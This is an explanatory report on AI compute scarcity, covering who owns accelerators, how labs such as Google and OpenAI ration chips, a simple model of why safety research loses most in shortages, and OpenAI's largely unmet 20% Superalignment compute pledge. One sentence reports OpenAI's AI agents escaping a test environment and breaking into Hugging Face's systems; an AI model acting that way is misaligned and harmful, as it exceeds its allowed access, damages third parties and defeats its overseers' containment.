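# Compute scarcity and access to computing power for AI safety, academic and evaluation research

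## What compute is, who holds it and who depends on it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The people who study whether AI systems are safe want the same chips as the people who build and sell those systems, and when there are too few, some users go without.

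Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which turn an input into an output by multiplying and adding very large quantities of numbers. Most of these operations do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands of them at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor. GPUs, which work this way, were first made for computer graphics, and researchers began using them for AI around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). It also points out that data and algorithms, the other technical ingredients of AI, are easy to copy and share, whereas a chip is a physical object whose owner can stop others from using it.

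### Three jobs for the same chips

To train a model, a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal values to improve its outputs. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of accelerators and lasts months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100s for three to five and a half months.

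Research experiments take more compute than final training runs. Before a developer commits to a big run, it tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that final runs made up about 10% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimate about 23% and 12%. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the computation performed, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a carefully planned run does.

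Inference means running a finished model. Every answer to a customer requires inference, and OpenAI has around a billion users. Researchers also need inference to test models and study how they behave, but published figures for "inference" mostly cover serving customers.

A company can switch the same accelerators between serving customers and running experiments, but chip time used for one is unavailable for the other. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tells investors that it runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

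A GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, and is the usual unit for rentals and research grants. At $2 an hour, 20,000 H100s running all year cost about $350 million. GPU-hours count old and new chips alike, so analysts measure mixed stocks in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s with the same performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calculates this by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the H100's figure, 1,979 trillion, and multiplying by the number of chips. Nvidia's newer GB200 comes to 2.53 H100e, so 1,000 of them running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours but can in theory do the work of about 60,700 H100-hours. The method uses each chip's peak speed, and real workloads fall short of the peak by different amounts.

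### Who depends on it

Three groups of researchers rely on compute that somebody else mostly controls.

The first is the safety team at an AI company, which studies how to make the company's models safe and controllable. Such companies hold some of the largest stocks of accelerators in the world, and the team doesn't pay to use them. But it gets only what management assigns it from the pool that also serves paying customers and capabilities work (research and training meant to make models more able).

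Academic researchers get their compute from a mix of grants of GPU-hours on shared machines, clusters that their university or department owns, and cloud rental when the project budget allows. Governments pay for part of this. Sastry and colleagues list subsidised access for users outside the big technology companies as one of the ways states already intervene in compute.

Independent evaluators are public or private organizations, separate from the developer, that test its models. To run a model that anyone can download, an evaluator must own or rent accelerators. A closed model stays on the servers of the developer or its cloud partners, and the evaluator pays for usage as a customer would, unless the developer grants it free credits. Credits make testing affordable, but the evaluator loses some independence because it relies on the company it is testing.

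### Price, queue and refusal

Compute is scarce when users want more than they can get at the going price, or when some of them can't afford that price. Scarcity can limit a would-be user's access in different ways, and more money reliably solves only one of them.

When scarcity raises the price of compute, buyers who can pay more can still get chips. Anthropic normally books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customer demand exceeded that capacity in 2026, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at rates well above those in its long-term contracts, according to the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A company with Anthropic's revenue can absorb that expense, but a university laboratory on a fixed grant gets fewer hours of computing time when prices rise.

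When there is a queue for compute, buyers who have the money still have to wait. *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (Kawale and Srivastav, 2026) reports that, according to investors and founders in India, GPUs take three to four months to arrive, long enough for an engineering team to lose a whole quarter. Many of these startups have free cloud credits on top of their funding, so a lack of money did not hold them up in their first year.

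The most direct way for a holder of compute to limit access is to refuse to supply it. The Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* cites people familiar with the talks who say that Anthropic's chief executive spoke to Meta's head of AI in 2026 about obtaining capacity, and that Meta debated it and decided against it for the time being. If one of the best-funded buyers in the world can be refused, smaller buyers certainly can be too.

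A research grant in dollars helps when compute is expensive, helps less when researchers have to wait for it, and may not help at all when their request is refused. A safety team rarely has to pay for compute, but its managers can make it wait or turn down its request.

The industry has had two general shortages. The first came in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT set off a rush for compute. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled within the year, and an H100 on a one-year rental cost about $3 an hour. The second was clear by spring 2026, when Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that record spending still did not buy enough compute to meet demand. That shortage was continuing in November, and Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* identified memory chips as the main bottleneck.

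### Who holds it

Most accelerators belong to a handful of American companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owns about a quarter. Chinese companies together own just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad.

Who owns chips is a poor guide to who uses them, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from cloud companies. Google and Meta own huge numbers of chips, but their AI laboratories, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, do not get all of them. Google rents many of its chips to outside customers, and Meta uses many to choose the posts and advertisements that its users see.

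Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers had for research, training and inference combined at the end of 2025. Each figure is a median with a 90% interval, the range that contains 90% of the outcomes in Epoch's model.

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
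| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own disclosure of electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | An assumed share, about 46%, of Google's working chips |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | An OpenAI memo to investors about Anthropic's capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | An assumed share, about half, of Meta's working chips |
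| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about its data centres in Memphis |

The last column matters as much as the medians. OpenAI's figure is the best supported of the large ones. The company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a chip count by assuming that OpenAI's purchases followed Nvidia's sales mix. A second method, based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion of cloud spending and rental prices at the time, gave a similar figure of 1.64 million H100e.

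Anthropic's figure is less certain. It is based on a rival's memo, which claimed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or a late surge in capacity could explain the gap, and Epoch AI widened the interval to allow for error in the memo. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the total fleet is fairly well known, but the laboratory's share of it is largely guesswork. So nobody outside these companies can say whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind had more compute. There is also a small discrepancy in the SpaceXAI figure, which is 635,000 in Epoch's documentation and 615,000 in the announcement. The list includes no Chinese developers.

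The growth is easier to establish than the ranking. Epoch AI puts OpenAI at 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, about a 17-fold increase in two years. Electrical capacity rose less, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. On Epoch's figures, a gigawatt of GB200s does about 1.75 times the work of a gigawatt of H100s. The 17-fold estimate is uncertain because OpenAI rounded its figures. If its 2023 capacity was 0.15 or 0.25 gigawatts instead of 0.2, simple proportion gives growth of about 23 or 14 times. Despite this growth, OpenAI still ended up in a market with too few chips. Spending has kept rising since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* shows Anthropic's compute spending growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, with Anthropic's reaching nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

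Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for R&D and $2 billion on inference for customers in 2024. The R&D figure assumes that $1 billion of research compute, which press reports described as the annual portion of a cost spread over "multiple years", was spread over two years, so Epoch doubled it. In 2025 the split was roughly even, though R&D spending still grew, to about $8 billion, or some 900,000 H100e.

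Anthropic moved the other way. In 2025 it spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026, serving paying customers took at most 27% of a compute bill of almost $9 billion, while training, research and the company's own use of Claude took at least 66%. Anthropic says customers wanted more compute than it had throughout that period, so their low share partly reflects demand it could not meet. The company does not disclose how it decides the split. None of these figures, for either company, separates safety research from capabilities work.

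### What is left for everyone else

At the end of 2025, the five leading AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which is more tentative than Epoch AI's standard data, starts from the roughly 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold by then. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were running if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20% to 30% of the running total, and the laboratories of Google and Meta had perhaps another 15%.

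The later September medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the larger total but 51% of the smaller one, although a longer delay would also lower the estimates for Google and Meta. The share is therefore probably under half, but not certainly.

The remaining compute already runs smaller developers' models and open models that anyone can download, as well as recommendation systems, image and video generation, and work in biology and robotics. Academics and many evaluators have to get their computing time from this same share.

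The two largest independent developers' share of the world's compute may well rise, because they have been growing faster than the supply. OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock tripled. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which gave it the means to outbid others, and in May it agreed to rent all of xAI's first large data centre. Epoch AI gives the example of two companies that hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples. They would double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch doubts that this can go on for long, because once the leaders have absorbed most of the supply, they can grow only as fast as chip production. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year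 from a base of perhaps $1 trillion.

The compute available to others can grow even as the leaders' share rises. In that illustration, compute outside the two companies grows more than elevenfold over the first two and a half years. Outsiders feel the pressure sooner, as they compete for each new batch of chips. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause of the tight supply in early 2026 and of a rise of about 30% in the price of a GPU-hour. The two companies together held perhaps a fifth of the world's working stock at the time.

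## How an AI company divides a limited stock of chips

No large AI developer publishes its rules for dividing compute among its teams, so the rough account of the procedure below comes from former employees, anonymous sources and executives' remarks.

Managers divide the capacity they expect to have among the main uses for a fixed period, which at OpenAI has been a quarter. Research rarely goes to plan, so teams ask for more before the period ends, and managers can refuse, as OpenAI's did with its safety team. The training run for the next flagship model takes precedence over most such requests, because it needs a huge block of accelerators for months and the company can't easily take some away halfway through. Capacity promised to customers also takes precedence, since breaking a contract would lose the company money and damage its reputation. All other work is a residual use, meaning it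 gets only the capacity left over from these commitments.

Google is the best-documented example. The main account, *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Bloomberg, published in the Los Angeles Times, May 2026), draws on interviews with current and former employees.

### Google's internal market and what replaced it

At Google Brain, one of Google's two AI laboratories until 2023, researchers pursued their own projects with little supervision. Each received credits to spend on chips in an internal market, where the price moved with demand. Anna Goldie, a former Google researcher, recalls colleagues pooling their credits and using those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday.

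Under this system, a researcher whose experiment could wait had a reason to run it when demand for the chips was low, and one with a deadline could spend more credits now and run less later. No manager had to judge which experiments deserved to run. Someone with an unusual idea could test it with their own credits, or pool credits with a few friends who liked it. This suited a laboratory where many people ran small experiments, and former employees say that until fairly recently a meaningful project didn't need much compute. But a few friends could hardly pool enough credits to train a model on tens of thousands of chips.

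After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, Google invested heavily in large language models, and in 2023 it merged Brain with DeepMind, a London laboratory with a more top-down structure. Andrew Dai, who used to work at the merged laboratory, says it still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but supply gets tight whenever the company is training a large model. A researcher who wants more has to convince people higher up. Goldie, who has since co-founded the startup Ricursive Intelligence, says she no longer needs to "ask like 10 layers above me for permission".

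In the summer of 2025, Dai photographed a board game in progress and asked Gemini, Google's flagship model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build AI that understands images better, but after talking to colleagues he concluded that he would never get enough compute for it at Google, and he left to found a company, Elorian. He doesn't describe anyone turning him down, so a tally of rejected requests would miss an unusual project like his.

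Researchers who stay adapt their work to suit the people who allocate the chips. According to Dai, those who want more compute often choose short-term questions whose answers could go into the next version of Gemini, because leaders find such requests easier to approve. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, says that some researchers at the top laboratories work on language models even though their interests lie elsewhere. This work brings them compute, promotion and a part in a famous training run, and they may get no accelerators at all without it. McGrath is now chief scientist at Goodfire, a startup that studies the inner workings of AI models, as many safety researchers do.

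This makes allocation figures hard to interpret, even for someone inside the company. Some of the compute that Google records as work on Gemini presumably goes to projects that researchers have recast to fit Gemini. Working on Gemini also doesn't guarantee enough chips. Ioannis Antonoglou, who helped build it, thought Google gave too little compute to post-training, when developers refine a model after its main training. He left in 2024 to co-found a startup.

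### Flagship training and paying customers come first

Dai says that in 2024 Google withdrew compute it had promised to some researchers because a large training run needed the chips, and that this paused their projects for about a quarter and led some people to abandon their work. Dai now sees reliable access to compute as one of the main attractions of a startup, which can pay for a year's supply and be sure of keeping it.

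Training competes with other uses for a company's chips. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors", says Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher at the University of Washington. Google's search business wants the chips, its cloud business wants to rent them out, and Google DeepMind wants them for research and training. In the spring of 2026, Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracted work not yet counted as revenue, nearly doubled in a single quarter to more than $460 billion. Not all of that is for AI chips, but the portion that is limits what Google can give its own researchers. Google has also agreed to supply chips to Anthropic and Meta, so a researcher at Google DeepMind can lose computing time to a direct competitor.

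Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" that directs compute to the most important priorities and balances current customers' needs against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of its parent company Alphabet, has said that company leaders focus on making sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models. This is compatible with the researchers' complaints, because the flagship model uses most of the laboratory's compute, and an individual researcher can have low priority even if the laboratory as a whole has high priority.

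Several of the former employees who spoke to Bloomberg now run startups, which gives them a reason to say that Google leaves good ideas without enough chips. But Google's reply, as Bloomberg quoted it, did not address the 2024 pause. Goldie's story also suggests that the shortage was partly a matter of priorities, because Google offered her more compute to stay when she was about to leave. The offer was about as much compute as her startup later obtained after raising $335 million.

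In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Shazeer then co-led the development of Gemini. According to an October 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by the Hindustan Times, less than two years after his return he told one of his teams in a note that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI shortly afterwards. The timing suggests that the lost compute contributed to his departure, but he may have had other reasons. The Hindustan Times' *Star Google researcher joins OpenAI in coup for ChatGPT creator* quotes only his praise for his new team from his public announcement.

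People familiar with Google told the Journal that co-founder Sergey Brin sometimes overrides the formal procedure and moves compute to projects he considers important. They also said that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, was frustrated that long-term research got too little compute.

### OpenAI gives up Sora

OpenAI went further than pausing research and closed a product, its Sora video app. It had launched the app with Sora 2, a video-generating model, on 30 September 2025. On 24 March 2026 it announced it would discontinue the app, and the product was unavailable from 26 April, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora had been using significant compute during that year's shortage. OpenAI told Information Age that it had to prioritize "the highest-value uses" of its compute.

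Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company's top two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems. He said OpenAI would not have enough compute even for those two. In a transcript of what appears to be the same interview, posted by Versolexis, Brockman describes Sora's models as a different branch of technology from the GPT series and says that OpenAI would find it very hard to pursue both.

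OpenAI took on so many products partly because it feared having too many chips. In early 2025 it was buying huge amounts of compute without knowing whether revenue would keep up. In a podcast interview reported in 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the company started consumer and media businesses partly to keep its GPUs busy if revenue grew slowly. Demand then grew faster than expected, and the extra businesses were competing with the main ones for chips.

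OpenAI had reasons besides compute for closing Sora. Downloads of the app fell from about 3.3 million in November 2025 to 1.1 million in February 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Why OpenAI is shutting down its viral AI video app Sora*, and OpenAI wanted to catch up with Anthropic in selling to businesses. If Sora had been popular and profitable, OpenAI would probably have kept allocating chips to it. The decision may not be final, since The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company intended to bring the app back.

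Still, the closure shows that some customers have a weaker claim to computing power than others. Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and license more than 200 characters for use in Sora, but the deal ended when Sora closed. Individual subscribers can lose computing time even while a product stays open. In April 2026, users of Anthropic's coding tool reported hitting their usage limits sooner than they expected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026).

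### A simple model of the cuts

A small model with invented numbers illustrates why residual uses can lose so much more than others when compute is short.

Let C be the company's total compute. Each use i has a fixed commitment sᵢ, which it receives whatever happens, plus a share bᵢ of whatever remains after all the commitments. If S is the sum of the commitments, use i receives

xᵢ = sᵢ + bᵢ(C − S)

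The shares bᵢ add up to 1, so the company allocates exactly C. Suppose C is 100 and the company has committed 45 to customers and 30 to flagship training, so S is 75. The other uses divide the remaining 25, and safety research gets a fifth of that, which is 5. If C falls by 15%, to 85, the commitments still take 75 and only 10 remains. Safety research then gets 2, which is 60% less than before.

| Use | Commitment | Share of remainder | Compute when C = 100 | Compute when C = 85 | Change | If everyone lost 15% |
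|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 45 | none | 45 | 45 | 0% | 38.25 |
| Flagship training | 30 | none | 30 | 30 | 0% | 25.5 |
| Exploratory capabilities research | 0 | three-fifths | 15 | 6 | −60% | 12.75 |
| New products | 0 | one-fifth | 5 | 2 | −60% | 4.25 |
| Safety research | 0 | one-fifth | 5 | 2 | −60% | 4.25 |

The size of the loss follows from the formula. A use with no commitment receives x = b(C − S). If total compute changes by ΔC and the commitments stay the same, x changes by bΔC. Dividing this change by x gives the proportional change:

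Δx/x = ΔC/(C − S) = [C/(C − S)] × (ΔC/C)

The proportional change in total compute, ΔC/C, is therefore multiplied by C/(C − S). Here the multiplier is 100/25, or 4, so a 15% fall in total compute becomes a 60% fall for the residual uses. The share b cancels out, so a team with a larger share of the remainder starts with more compute but loses the same percentage. The multiplier depends on how much compute the company has already promised. It would be 2 if the commitments took up 50 of the 100 units, and 10 if they took up 90. With no commitments it would be 1, and every use would shrink by 15%. In the example, a 25% fall in total compute would leave the residual uses with nothing.

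The multiplier also applies when C increases. If C rises by 15% and the company makes no new commitments, safety research goes from 5 to 8. But companies generally buy chips because they have plans for them. If C doubles to 200 while commitments rise from 75 to 185, the remainder shrinks to 15 and safety research gets 3, less than before. The rapid growth of OpenAI's compute therefore doesn't by itself show that its safety researchers got more.

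A company can also run short of chips without losing any. If C stays at 100 and a new training run adds 10 to the commitments, the remainder falls from 25 to 15 and the allocation for safety research falls from 5 to 3, a cut of 40%. The Google pause of 2024 looks like an example, since Dai attributes it to a large training run rather than to a loss of chips.

Real companies have more options than the model includes. They can rent extra compute at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, or reduce their commitments by closing a product or tightening customers' limits. Managers can also change the shares, and they don't have to cut all residual uses equally. In 2024, for example, Google paused some projects and let others continue. No one outside these companies knows the real commitments or shares, so the multiplier of 4 is not an estimate for any of them.

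### Why safety research may have a weak claim

The evidence from Google and OpenAI concerns exploratory research and a consumer product, so it doesn't directly show what happened to safety research at either company. The argument for expecting safety research to get only the chips left over from other uses is based on incentives.

A company trying to make money will give each GPU-hour to the use that benefits it most, but much of the benefit of safety research goes to other people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one GPU-hour of safety research prevents an average of $10 of harm, of which $2 would have fallen on the company as lawsuits, repairs or lost customers and $8 on everyone else. If a customer will pay $4 for the same hour, the company does better by serving the customer, even though society loses more than the customer pays. Competition weakens the incentive further, because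 a company that publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour in a model pays the full cost of finding it, while its rivals can use it for free.

This argument may not hold if the customer gets much more out of the hour than the $4 it costs, because serving the customer could then be better for society too. The benefits of long-term capabilities research also come late and go partly to other people, and Hassabis's reported frustration suggests that this research gets too few chips as well. But a company can keep a capabilities discovery to itself and profit from it in its next model, whereas a safety method does the most good when every developer uses it. Capabilities research may also create risks for outsiders that the company has no financial reason to count in full.

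Serving customers also pays for research, including safety research. BestHub's *OpenAI's Internal Power Struggle*, a weak, second-hand source, describes an email by Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, about a 2023 dispute over GPUs between OpenAI's research and product staff. Scott reportedly argued that the researchers had as many GPUs as they did only because of the product side. If so, moving chips from customers to research would help the researchers at first but could leave the company with less money for chips later.

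A company that is short of chips can still give them to research that has no customers, if its leaders want the research badly enough to treat it as a commitment. Altman said in October 2026 that OpenAI had used about $10 million of compute on a single mathematical proof, and several hundred million dollars' worth on mathematics research in total, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI创始人奥特曼谈Codex宕机、Token计费争议与多智能体算力竞赛* (2026). At $2 an hour, $10 million would rent about 570 H100s for a year. The project tested how far many AI agents working together could go, so it was also capabilities work, and it was good publicity. But nobody had ordered the proof, and OpenAI paid for it in a year when it said it did not have enough compute for its two most important products.

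Much therefore depends on who speaks for safety research when managers set the budget. At OpenAI, chief research officer Mark Chen took over responsibility for safety work from Altman in March 2026, according to press reports cited by Axios. This puts safety research under an executive with influence over the research budget, but he also oversees the company's other research and has to weigh safety research against it.

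### Safety work that a release depends on

Some safety work has a much stronger claim on chips because the company can't sell its next model without it. Before a release, staff test the model for dangerous abilities, train it to refuse harmful requests and build systems to monitor its use. If the company's own rules, a regulator or large customers require this work, skipping it delays the model's revenue. The company then commits chips to the work, much as it does for flagship training.

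In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (September 2026), Brockman says that OpenAI treats safety, security and alignment (getting a model to act as its developers intend) as requirements alongside capability, and that they are becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". He also says that much of the compute behind Astra, OpenAI's newest model at the time, went into safety and alignment. But he gives no figure and was promoting the model, so the interview is better evidence of how OpenAI wants to present its priorities than of how it divides its chips.

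OpenAI moved resources quickly when it stood to suffer much of the harm from another safety failure. After its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems. However, it reassigned staff rather than chips, and they worked on security rather than research.

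Release work changes the result of the model above. Suppose safety still gets 5 units out of 100, but 4 of them are now committed to testing and safeguards and included in the total of 75. The other unit goes to open-ended safety research, which gets 4% of the remaining 25. When total compute falls to 85, release work keeps its 4 units and open-ended research drops from 1 unit to 0.4. Safety as a whole loses 12%, slightly less than the company's 15%, but open-ended research loses 60%. A company could truthfully report that it had protected its safety compute through a shortage even though its long-term safety research had lost most of its compute.

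The commitment can also be weak when a company writes its own release rules, because the company then decides how much testing is enough. If a chip shortage slows that testing, managers can postpone the release, take compute from another team or run fewer tests.

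## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute to safety research

Open-ended safety research usually has no guaranteed access to compute. In July 2023 OpenAI tried to provide it by promising a fifth of its compute to safety work that no product launch depended on. Ten months later it disbanded the main team doing that work, and people close to the team say the team received only a small part of the promised compute.

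### The promise

The pledge appeared in *Introducing Superalignment*, a blog post of 5 July 2023 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. They wanted to work out within four years how people could control a superintelligence, an AI system much smarter than humans. Current alignment methods depend on people judging what a model does, and Sutskever and Leike argued that people could not reliably judge a system much smarter than they are. They planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of compute. A new Superalignment team, led by the two of them, would do the main research.

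OpenAI worded the pledge in two ways in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, after introducing the team, it wrote that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Later, it wrote that the same 20% was for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" over the next four years, and that it expected many teams to contribute. It did not explain in either place how it would measure the 20% or when in the four years it would provide the compute. The word "secured" is also unclear, because a company can sign a contract for chips long before they arrive.

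Journalists and interviewers described the size of the pledge differently. The Decoder reported it as 20% of "today's" secured computing power. The South China Morning Post wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which sounds like a larger amount that includes future deliveries. A few weeks later Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Leike for the podcast 80,000 Hours, told listeners that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. Leike was more careful in episode *24* of the podcast AXRP (2023), where he spoke of 20% of the compute "secured so far". But he had also tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire reported in *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), and anyone who saw only the tweet could easily have thought he meant a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

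A source told *Fortune* that even the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth, according to Kahn's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024).

The most generous of these three readings would give the team four times as much compute as either of the others. If OpenAI had secured 10,000 GPUs by July 2023, a fifth of them throughout would be 2,000 GPUs for four years, or 8,000 GPU-years. At 5% a year, the team would have 500 GPUs for four years, or 2,000 GPU-years. It would also get 2,000 GPU-years if it had 1% (100 GPUs) for three years and the remaining 17% (1,700 GPUs) in the fourth.

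There is a reasonable case for providing most of the compute late, because the plan needed vast amounts only once an automated researcher existed to use it, and in 2023 nobody had built one. But a team that expects most of its chips in the fourth year still has to do enough research in the first three to know what to run on them.

### What people close to the team say it received

Kahn's article, which Fortune published on 21 May 2024, draws on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI never set aside the promised compute. The team instead got a far smaller amount through the company's regular budget, which managers reassessed every quarter. Between budgets, researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra GPU capacity for new projects, but the sources said managers routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research,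 passed on the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team never had anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, though they gave no exact share. The company's later growth can't explain the gap, because the baseline is fixed at that date.

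The sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. At the time, departing employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it in public. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause and was changing its exit paperwork. The fear was reasonable, but because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge how much each one knew about the budget or whether any had a grievance.

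Leike, the team's co-leader, confirmed publicly that a shortage of compute had slowed its work. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote on X that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Goldman and Kahn reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (2024). He gave no percentage, and "sometimes" is milder than the routine refusals that Kahn's sources described.

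Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that its share was between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. The figure appeared in Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation of Altman, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI #16*. A researcher on the team added that most of this compute was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Leike complained to Murati, who reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

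Thezvi, a harsh critic of Altman, thought the article was mostly fair but objected that its style made events look suspicious. Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, also summarised the article and gave the same figure of 1% to 2%. However, it said that all of the team's compute was on the oldest hardware, while the researcher had said that most of it was.

Fortune's six sources and The New Yorker's four may well include some of the same people, since the team had only about 25 members when it closed, so they shouldn't be counted as ten separate witnesses. The two accounts agree on the main point, and OpenAI's reported denial concerns the reason for the poor hardware rather than the percentage.

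The percentage could mean slightly different things. If it is a share of all OpenAI's compute, including the chips that serve customers, the team's share of research compute was higher. Epoch AI estimates that about five-sevenths of OpenAI's 2024 spending went to R&D, so 1% to 2% of the total would be 1.4% to 2.8% of research compute. The team's share of computing power could also be lower than the percentage suggests, because its chips were old. If the four people were counting GPU-hours, and a chip in the oldest cluster did half as much work as the company's average chip, the team had 0.5% to 1% of the computing power. Both adjustments leave the share far below 20%.

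### How growth shrinks a fixed promise

If a company pledges a share of the chips it has today, the pledge becomes a smaller share of its total compute as it buys more. Epoch AI's estimates, rounded, put the growth of OpenAI's compute at 4-fold in one year and 17-fold in two. At that rate, 20% of the original stock would be 5% of the total after one year (20%/4) and about 1.2% after two (20%/17).

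That second figure falls inside the range The New Yorker reported, but growth in OpenAI's compute cannot explain it, because OpenAI disbanded the team too soon. OpenAI made the pledge in July 2023 and disbanded the team in May 2024, a little over ten months later. If its compute grew 4 times a year, it would have grown about 3.3 times by then, and a fifth of the original stock would still have been 6% of the total. Epoch AI finds that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers has grown 2.5 times a year since 2019, and at that slower rate the fifth would have been about 9%.

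The table applies the faster rate to each reading of the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | Share of all compute, July 2023 | May 2024 (3.3 times the compute) | July 2024 (4 times) | July 2025 (17 times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock throughout | 20% | 6% | 5% | 1.2% |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.5% | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| 1–2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then the rest | 1–2% | 0.3–0.6% | 0.25–0.5% | 0.06–0.12% |
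| A fifth of all compute as it grows | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A fifth of OpenAI's compute at the time of the pledge would equal 2% of the total once the company's compute had grown tenfold, and 1% once it had grown twentyfold. If compute quadrupled every year, this would take about 20 months and 26 months, respectively.

The weak point in this calculation is the starting stock, because Epoch AI's series for OpenAI begins at the end of 2023 and the company may have grown faster in the months just before. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI had roughly 170,000 H100e in May 2024, so tenfold growth would mean it had only 17,000 in July 2023 and then expanded sixfold by December. That is conceivable for chips already running, but the pledge covered compute that OpenAI had "secured", which probably included chips on order. Counting those makes the starting stock larger and the growth smaller. The New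 Yorker also described the pledged compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars, whereas a fifth of 17,000 H100s for four years would cost only about $240 million at $2 an hour each.

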